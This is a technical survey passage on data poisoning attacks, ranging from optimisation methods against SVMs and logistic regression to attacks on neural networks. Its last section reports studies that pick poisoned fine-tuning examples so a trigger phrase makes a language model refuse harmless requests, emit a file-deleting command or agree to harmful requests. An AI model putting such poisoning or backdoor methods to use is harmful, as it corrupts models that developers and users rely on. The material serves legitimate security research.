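The proof is short for the SVM. The positive poisoning points contribute $-\sum_k \alpha_k x_k$ to the gradient, where each $\alpha_k$ is between 0 and 1, and every point with $\alpha_k > 0$ has a margin of at most 1. Let $a = \sum_k \alpha_k$ and $\bar x$ be the average of the points weighted by $\alpha_k$. Then $a$ copies of $\bar x$ make the same contribution. The average is permitted because the permitted set is convex. The average also has a margin of at most 1, and $a$ is no larger than the original number of points. The same argument applies to the negative points.

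In logistic regression, the weights in the average are the probabilities $\sigma(-m_k)$, where $m_k$ is the margin of point $k$ under the target. The average point has its own probability, so the number of copies has to be adjusted. Koh and colleagues show that the adjusted number never exceeds the original number of points, because the logarithm of $\sigma$ is concave. For example, two points with margins of 0 and $-2$ have the same effect as about 1.77 copies of their weighted average.

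The theorem has several conditions:

- **Convex permitted sets.** The average of two permitted points with the same label must also be permitted. Word counts and categories violate this, since they cannot take fractional values.
- **Fractional copies.** The theorem may call for 1.77 copies of a point. Rounding this to a whole number changes the fitted model slightly.
- **Fixed regularisation.** The proof assumes that the strength of the regularisation relative to the total loss does not depend on how many points the attacker adds.

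For an SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ distinct points suffice. The theorem does not cover ridge regression, where the gradient is quadratic in the features.

The result holds for every attainable model, including the most damaging one, so it also simplifies the original bilevel problem. An attacker who adds 124 e-mails to a spam filter's training data only has to optimise two distinct e-mails and choose how many copies of each to add.

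### Choosing the target

A good target has a high error on test data but a low loss on the clean training data. The low loss matters because the learner minimises its loss on all the data. If another model fits the clean data much better, a few poisoning points can't make up the difference.

To find such targets, Koh and colleagues take test examples that the clean model fits badly, flip their labels, add one or more copies of each to the clean training set, and train a model on the result. The flipped labels raise the model's test error. The clean model already fits most of the flipped examples well, so the new model can fit them too without losing much accuracy on the clean data. They vary the number of copies and the threshold for a bad fit to get many candidate targets, then run the KKT attack on each and keep the most damaging result.

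The table compares this attack with the hypergradient method on an SVM spam filter trained on the Enron e-mail collection. The training set had 4,137 messages, the attacker added 3% more, and the clean model's error was 2.9%. Before training, the learner discarded the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. The last column gives the error when the attacker didn't know the test set and had to optimise against the training data.

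| Method | Test error | Time to reach 17% error | Test error, test set unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergradient | 18.3% | 286 minutes | 10.9% |
| KKT attack | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 16.5% |
| Min–max search with a target | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 19.0% |

The min–max search extends the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the point that the current model fits worst. That method can waste its poisoning budget on points that no reasonable model would fit. Koh and colleagues therefore allow only points that the target model fits well, which pulls the learned model towards it.

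The KKT attack was more than 600 times faster than the hypergradient method, even though only the hypergradient method used a graphics processor. The hypergradient method also used the two-point theorem, so the speedup comes from avoiding the repeated training and the linear systems. On 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 word counts each, the hypergradient method was too slow to run, while the two attacks that fix a target model first raised the error from 12% to as much as 29%.

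The difference in error is less certain than the difference in speed. In the 2018 preprint of the same study, a slightly different version of the hypergradient attack reached at least 21% error on the Enron data.

#### What the attacker gives up

The best target is the most damaging model that the budget can reach, and the label-flipping heuristic is not guaranteed to find it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, raise this objection and add that good targets can be hard to obtain. The attacker could optimise the target too, but that would bring back the products of weights and features, and with them the original non-convex problem. Even the best poisoning points for a given target therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

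The target model may also be unreachable, though an attack that aims for it can still do harm. Koh and colleagues found that attacks sometimes worked better when they missed a very damaging target than when they exactly reached a less damaging one.

### Which targets are within reach?

The stationarity condition gives a lower bound on the number of poisoning points. Suppose the attacker in the three-point example wants the weight to be $-0.25$. The gradient of the clean objective there is $3\bar w - 1 = -1.75$, so the poisoning points must contribute 1.75 in total to cancel it. A poisoning point $(x, 1)$ contributes $(\bar w x - 1)\,x = -0.25x^2 - x$, which is at most 1, so one point is not enough. Two points are enough, since $x = -3$ contributes 0.75 and $x = -2$ contributes 1.

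If nothing limits the features and labels, one point can make least squares fit any target. When $G$ is not zero, the attacker can add a point with features $x = G$ and label $y = \bar w^\top G + 1$, whose gradient is $-G$. In the three-point example, a point with feature 299 and label 29,901 raises the weight to 100. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) proves the corresponding result that any poisoning fraction above zero is enough to reach any target, with or without regularisation.

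Logistic regression is different. Taking the scalar product of the stationarity condition with $\bar w$ shows how the loss would change if all the weights grew in proportion. An example with margin $m$ contributes $-m\,\sigma(-m)$. This can be arbitrarily large, but it never falls below about $-0.278$, its value at a margin of 1.28. Let $c$ be the average contribution of the clean examples. Without regularisation, the poisoning points can cancel the clean gradient only if

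$$\frac{q}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{c}{0.278} \approx 3.6\,c .$$

Lu and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient if $c$ is not zero and the attacker can place points anywhere. If $c$ is negative, any positive fraction is enough.

If a target gives every clean example a margin of $-2$, then $c = 1.76$ and the attacker needs more than six times as many poisoning points as clean examples. If the target's weights are 20 times smaller, every clean margin is $-0.1$ and the attacker needs only 19% as many poisoning points as clean examples. Both targets misclassify every clean example, so the threshold limits which model the attacker can reach but does not by itself limit the loss of accuracy. But to reach the weaker target with so few points, the attacker has to put them about 13 times as far from the decision boundary as the clean examples, and constraints on the features may rule this out.

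Lu and colleagues tested an attack that moves the poisoning points by gradient descent until their gradients cancel $G$ as nearly as possible. One target was a logistic regression for handwritten digits whose accuracy was 70.9 percentage points below the clean model's 92.4%. Their ten-class version of the threshold implies that reaching this target requires at least about 29% as many poisoning points as clean points. With 10%, the attack missed the target but cut accuracy by 63.8 points. A rival attack that did not use a target cut it by 4.0 points.

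Much of this damage came from poisoned images with pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the attack lowered accuracy by 26.8 points instead of 63.8.

#### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, build the attack one point at a time. They train a model $w_t$ on the clean data and the poisoning points added so far, then add the point where the loss of $w_t$ exceeds the target's loss by the most. Fitting that point pulls the learner towards the target. If the loss is convex, the regularisation is strongly convex and some dataset could produce the target, they prove that the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks at least as fast as $(\log T)/T$ after $T$ points. But the guarantee sets no limit on the number of points, so it does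 not show that a given budget is enough.

They also derive a lower bound on the number of points. If the learner fits $\bar w$ to the poisoned data, no other model $v$ can have a lower total training objective. The poisoning points must therefore make up for any advantage that $v$ has on the clean data. With a fixed regularisation term, this gives

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{L(D_0, \bar w) - L(D_0, v)}{\max_{(x,y)} \left[\ell(v; x, y) - \ell(\bar w; x, y)\right]}$$

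for every $v$ that makes the denominator positive. The models trained during the attack supply candidates for $v$ at no extra cost.

The bound was fairly tight for SVMs that predicted income from census data. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify everyone in a chosen group used between 1,866 and 2,163 poisoning points, 12–16% more than the proven minimum for the models they produced. On two image datasets, the attacks used 1.3 to 2.1 times the minimum. Suya and colleagues give no bounds for logistic regression because they could not compute the maximum in the bound's denominator exactly.

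Suya and colleagues compared their gradual attack with the KKT attack. On the image datasets, the two did about equally well against SVMs. Against logistic regression, the KKT attack often failed. For one group in the census data, 1,630 points from the gradual attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.5%, while the same number from the KKT attack left it at 95.8%. They attribute the failure to the KKT attack's non-convex objective.

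The change of variables that Moreira Costa and colleagues use, $h = s\,x$ with $s$ the probability of the wrong label, can remove this non-convexity. The gradient of a positive poisoning point is then $-h$, and the attacker can relax the link between $s$ and $x$ to

$$\bar w^\top h \;\le\; s \log\frac{1-s}{s} .$$

The right-hand side is concave in $s$, so the constraint is convex. The relaxation gives the attacker no extra power, because a solution with slack corresponds to a fractional copy of the point $h/s$. The two-point theorem for logistic regression relies on the same convexity.

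### Do linear classifiers need bilevel methods?

*The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) argues that attackers can skip the bilevel problem when the learner is a linear classifier. Its heuristic puts each poisoning point where the examples of one class are densest and gives it the label of another class. To reduce the number of variables, it builds each point by combining 15 to 30 real examples. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but not the training set, and never trains a model.

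The experiments used 400 training images for pairs of handwritten digits and 300 for pairs of photograph classes. Poisoning points made up 20% of the final training set. The table gives the average time to compute an attack, with the range across image pairs and two strengths of regularisation.

| Learner and data | Heuristic | Hypergradient method |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 11 seconds | 2.1–2.8 minutes |
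| Logistic regression, digits | 11 seconds | 4.4–7.7 minutes |
| SVM, photographs | 6–7 seconds | 0.7–1.9 minutes |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 7–9 seconds | 1.8–4.9 hours |

The paper describes the damage as comparable to that of the hypergradient attacks, and sometimes greater when regularisation was weak. Those attacks are local searches, although the paper presents them as exact solutions of the bilevel problem. The experiments therefore show that a heuristic that needs little compute can match a local search, but not that it comes close to the worst attack. The experiments also used small training sets and a large share of poison. In the spam experiment with 3% poison, the KKT attack did more damage than the hypergradient method in a fraction of the time, so an attack can avoid repeated training and still use the learner's optimality conditions. Koh and colleagues also tried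 adding test examples with flipped labels. This did much less damage than their optimised attacks, perhaps partly because the learner removed unusual points.

For regression, the evidence mostly favours bilevel methods. Gradient attacks usually beat the crude attack of pushing random points to the ends of their range, and solver-based attacks, starting with those in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, were stronger still. But the solver-based gains were measured against other bilevel methods, so they do not show how a well-designed heuristic for regression would perform.

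The results for classification and regression are compatible. A mislabelled example in a dense region conflicts with many clean examples, which may be enough to damage a classifier. In regression, a point's influence depends on both its residual and its features, so its exact position may matter more. An attacker can run the heuristic first and use its points to start a bilevel search. A defender can use the heuristic to show with little compute that a classifier is vulnerable, but a failed attack would not show that the classifier is safe.

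## What remains of the reformulation when the learner is a neural network?

The training loss of a neural network is generally non-convex, so a zero gradient no longer identifies the model that training produces. The attack is still a bilevel problem, but its KKT reformulation can have solutions that no learner would return. Exact replacements are known only for networks so wide that they behave like kernel SVMs and for training runs short enough to write out in an integer program. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly differentiate through some or all of the training steps.

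### Stationary points that training never reaches

A network with a single weight is enough to break the replacement. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $w$ twice, so that an input of 1 gives the output $w^2$, and the correct output is 1. A quarter of the squared error is $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which equals $w^4/4 - w^2/2$ plus a constant. As a simplified stand-in for a poisoning point, let the attacker choose a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1 that tilts the training loss:

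$$L(x, w) = \frac{w^4}{4} - \frac{w^2}{2} - xw .$$

The attacker wants the output $w^2$ to be as small as possible.

Stationarity requires $w^3 - w = x$. At $x = 0$, the solutions are $w = -1$, $0$ and $1$. The loss is $-1/4$ at $w = \pm 1$, but $w = 0$ is a local maximum with a loss of 0. The single-level problem allows all three, so its optimum is $x = 0$, $w = 0$, with an output of 0. A learner that minimises its loss would return $-1$ or $1$ there, and any other $x$ would move the weight further from zero. The lowest output the attacker can achieve is therefore 1, the same as with no attack.

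The true solution is not even a stationary point of the single-level problem. A solver that starts at $x = 0$, $w = 1$ can lower the weight to 0.95 by setting $x$ to about $-0.09$. For this $x$, the weight 0.95 is only a local minimum of the loss, and the global minimum is near $-1.04$.

Economists ran into this difficulty long before research on poisoning neural networks began. Dempe (2023), in *Bilevel Transformations*, credits James Mirrlees with finding that the KKT replacement requires a convex lower level. Mirrlees studied contracts in which an employer sets the pay and a worker then chooses how hard to work. Economists had been replacing the worker's problem with its first-order condition, and Mirrlees constructed a case in which the best contract is not a stationary point of the resulting problem. The replacement also works without convexity if the loss's only stationary point is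 its global minimum, but neural networks rarely have such a loss.

If the learner always reached a global minimum of a smooth loss, the single-level problem would at least give an upper bound on the damage, but real training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. The table shows the best attack in the example under four assumptions about the learner.

| Assumption about the learner | Best $x$ | Final weight | Output $w^2$ |
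|---|---|---|---|
| Returns any stationary point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a global minimum | 0 | −1 or 1 | 1 |
| Runs gradient descent from $w = -1$ until it converges | 0.3849 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| Takes ten gradient steps of size 0.25 from $w = -1$ | 0.675 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A learner that converges to a local minimum is easier to attack than one that finds the global minimum, but the attack is fragile. If $x$ rises to 0.39, that local minimum disappears, the weight moves to 1.16, and the output is 1.34. The attack on the ten-step learner depends on the length of training, because it works by having training stop as the weight passes zero, where the gradient is $-0.675$. With further training the weight would settle at 1.24 and the output would be 1.54, which is worse for the attacker than no attack.

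The ten-step learner can also exceed the upper bound. If $x$ must lie between 0.5 and 1, every stationary weight is at least 1.19, so the lowest output in the single-level problem is 1.42. The attack at $x = 0.675$ still brings the ten-step learner's output to about zero.

### Comparing the loss with its minimum

The value-function reformulation, introduced earlier to avoid multipliers, removes the false solution. It requires $L(x, w) \le \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the lowest training loss for that $x$. In the example $\varphi(0) = -1/4$, so the constraint excludes $w = 0$, where the loss is 0. The definition doesn't involve derivatives, and the form given in Schmidt's (2026) lecture slides on bilevel optimisation also covers followers whose variables must be integers.

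The constraint is exact, but it violates the regularity conditions that solvers rely on, because no weight has a loss below the minimum and so the inequality can never hold strictly. The function $\varphi$ can also have a kink. Here it has one at the solution, $x = 0$, where the global minimum switches from a negative weight to a positive one and $\varphi$ is approximately $-\frac14 - |x|$ nearby. Ye and Zhu (2010), in *New Necessary Optimality Conditions for Bilevel Programs*, combine the value function with the KKT conditions to get optimality conditions for non-convex problems, and note that the KKT replacement alone is generally not valid for such problems.

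Penalty methods move the constraint into the objective. In the example, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{x,\,w} \; w^2 + \rho\,\big[L(x, w) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

for some large $\rho$. The solution has $x = 0$ and an output of $1 - 2/\rho$ when $\rho$ is above 2. That is 0.8 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.98 for $\rho = 100$, while the real learner gives 1. A finite penalty therefore overstates the attack. According to Solla and Royset, such methods avoid second derivatives of the learner's objective. Many of them assume that this objective is strongly convex, though some extend to non-convex ones.

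For a neural network, the difficulty is computing $\varphi$, which requires the global minimum of the training loss. An attacker can estimate $\varphi$ by training the current model further and recording the loss it reaches. If that training stops in a poor local minimum, the estimate is too high and the constraint is too loose. In the example, gradient descent from exactly $w = 0$ never moves, so the estimated gap is zero and the false solution satisfies the constraint.

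Large networks can often bring the training loss close to zero, and since the usual losses are never negative, the loss is then close to its global minimum. But many different models may fit the training data equally well, and the value-function constraint is optimistic, meaning it lets the attacker pick a more harmful model than training would return. Even a global optimum of the reformulated problem therefore gives only an upper bound on the damage to a learner that fits its data this well, and a real attack may not reach that bound.

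### Differentiating through training

The attacker can instead treat training as a fixed sequence of $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, as the certificates that encode each training step do. The final weights $w_T$ are then an explicit function of the poisoning points $P$, and the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the damage. Let $H_t$ and $B_t$ be the derivatives of the training gradient with respect to the weights and the poisoning features at step $t$. Start with $a = \nabla A(w_T)$ and $g = 0$, then go through the steps from last to first:

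$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\,B_t^\top a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta\,H_t\,a .$$

At the end, $g$ is the hypergradient. The calculation doesn't need an invertible Hessian, but each update has to be differentiable.

The earlier formula for the hypergradient can fail badly here because it assumes that the gradient stays at zero as the data change. At the end of the ten-step run in the example, the weight rises by about 4 per unit of $x$, but the formula implies that it falls by 1. An attacker who followed the formula would move $x$ in the wrong direction.

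An attacker who follows the gradient through training finds at best a local optimum, and only for the training run they simulated. Different starting weights, a different order of examples or a longer run may change the best attack.

#### Back-gradient optimisation

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attack to poison a deep network through all its layers. Storing the weights from every training step takes too much memory for a large network, so the attack reconstructs them during the backward pass by undoing one update at a time. It also stops training early, typically after 60 to 200 steps.

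The reconstruction is approximate for ordinary gradient descent because it undoes each step with the gradient at the later weights, whereas training used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the example, undoing the last of the ten steps this way gives a weight of $-0.168$ instead of the true value, $-0.135$.

In tests on spam, the network had one hidden layer with ten units, and the training set had only 100 e-mails. Poisoning 15% of the training data raised the network's error to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for logistic regression. The deep network tested was a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images to recognise the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images had no significant effect on it, although a similar attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might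 be more resilient, but noted that their evaluation was preliminary. The weak result could also mean that the search missed better attacks.

#### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) got strong results by looking only two training steps ahead. Its targeted attack altered images of dogs, for example, so that the trained network would mistake one particular bird for a dog. The poisoned images kept their correct labels and looked almost normal.

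The attacker does not know the victim's starting weights or the order of its training data, and images optimised against one network often failed on others. Huang and colleagues therefore trained 24 networks and kept them at different stages of training. For each network, they simulated two training steps on the poisoned data and measured how close the target image was to getting the wrong label. They averaged the results, adjusted the poisoned images, trained each network a little further and repeated this 60 times. Networks that reached the end of training started again from new random weights. Computing 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

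The victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 1% of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. When the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker already had, about 25 poisoned images were enough for every attack to succeed. The poisoned images also worked against Google's commercial training service, which hides its training method, succeeding in more than 15% of cases when they made up 0.5% of the training data.

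This procedure minimises an average over short stretches of training, in the hope that many small effects will add up over a full run. It doesn't solve the bilevel problem, even locally. Overall accuracy barely changed unless the attacker poisoned 10% of the images, so the success of targeted attacks didn't show whether an attacker could make a deep network less accurate in general.

### Lowering overall accuracy

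In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, whereas earlier studies had often used small subsets. They found that for a fixed share of poison, attacks did less damage on larger training sets, so results from 100 or 1,000 examples can make an attack look stronger than it is.

Their own attack alternates between one step for the attacker and 20 training steps for the learner. The attacker's step uses the hypergradient formula, but its direction is only approximate because the learner's gradient may not be zero at that point. The attack uses a second neural network to generate all the poisoned images at once instead of optimising them one by one. The table shows how many percentage points test accuracy falls when the attacker adds 3% poisoned images. The earlier gradient method is back-gradient optimisation for the digits and an untargeted version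 of MetaPoison for the photographs.

| Learner and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Earlier gradient method | Attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 69.4% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
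| ResNet-18, photographs | 95.0% | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours to attack the convolutional network on the digits, while the new attack took 75. Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally harder to poison than logistic regression. But the two attacks on the same network differed more than tenfold, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence about the network itself.

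#### Exact gradients for whole training runs

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found much stronger attacks by differentiating through the whole of training. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the network's state at a few points and recomputes the states in between when the backward pass needs them. For 1,000 steps, a version that repeatedly splits training in half would keep about 20 states in memory and need about as much computation as 11 training runs. Unlike undoing the training steps, recomputing them recovers the earlier weights exactly if training is deterministic.

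An exact gradient can still be useless, and for standard training methods Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values. The backward pass multiplies by $1 - \eta H_t$ at every step, and the product can explode where the loss curves downwards. In the one-weight example, this factor is 1.25 near $w = 0$, so 100 such steps would multiply the derivative by about five billion.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the learner. They compared variants of the network by training each on slightly different data and checking whether its weights changed steadily. Wider layers, a smaller output scale and a different order of operations within the network all helped, with little loss of accuracy. They call such training *metasmooth*.

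They then attacked a network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could replace 1,000 images, or 2.5%, and choose both the pixels and the labels, as long as the values were valid. In each round, they trained a new network from random weights on freshly shuffled data, computed the exact gradient of the validation loss, and adjusted the poisoned images. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. Lu and colleagues' 2023 gradient-cancelling attack lowered it by less than one point under the same pixel limits.

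The difference may arise because cancelling the gradient only makes the target a stationary point. In the one-weight example, the gradient is already zero at $w = 0$ when $x = 0$, but training moves away from that point. An attack that follows the training steps is judged by the model that training reaches.

A real victim would not modify its training to help the attacker, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard network on the same poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage carried over, although the attack had never used that network's gradients. Earlier attacks therefore failed to lower accuracy by more than a few points largely because they searched poorly for effective poisons. The new result is only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the attacker could not choose which images to replace. It is not directly comparable with the 5.5-point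 drop in the table, which came from a different network and an attacker who could not change labels.

### Choosing examples for large language models

Recent work on language models has gone further in searching for harmful backdoors than for poison that lowers general quality. Halder and colleagues measured the effect of random, unoptimised poison in pretraining. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) searched for the strongest backdoors in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The attacker's three tasks were to use a trigger phrase to make LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, refuse harmless requests, output a command that deletes files, or agree to harmful requests.

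The attacker had a pool of 800 or 900 poisoned examples and could add only a few of them to the clean data. With the trigger and the number of examples fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the attacker chose. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from 900, and an exact test of each choice requires fine-tuning a model.

Gradient methods avoid most of this work by giving each example a score. One such method, which Muhamed and colleagues call bilevel influence, uses the same inverse Hessian as the hypergradient to estimate the effect of adding an example. Their own method fine-tunes models on a sample of sets, trains a small language model to predict the success of a whole set from its text, and uses the predictions to choose which sets to test next. The table gives the average success rate on the three tasks in a smaller version of the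 experiment that used two to five poisoned examples.

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Bilevel influence | 10 | 30% |
| Best gradient-based score | 10 | 40% |
| Best gradient-based score | 1,500 | 56% |
| Best of randomly chosen sets | 1,500 | 56% |
| Learned prediction for whole sets | 1,500 | 77% |

With 1,500 runs each, the best gradient-based score did no better on average than random choice, partly because such scores add up the effects of single examples, while the real effects interact. On the refusal task, a search that added the best available example at each step succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

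Optimising an inaccurate score harder can weaken the attack. On a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples. A gradient-based method then chose sets with higher scores, but its success rate fell from 36% to 16%, while the learned method's rose from 60% to 68%.

The learned method needs no access to the model's weights, so Muhamed and colleagues could also apply it to Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. Two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones achieved 72% success after 200 fine-tuning runs. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%.

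These searches give no certificate. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen set can fall short of the best set they considered, but the limit depends on prediction errors that can only be known by fine-tuning on those sets. When they doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples the same, the attacks never succeeded if each training step used all the data, but some runs on the same data reached 71% if each step used a small random batch. A defender who tests only one training procedure could therefore miss an attack that works under another.
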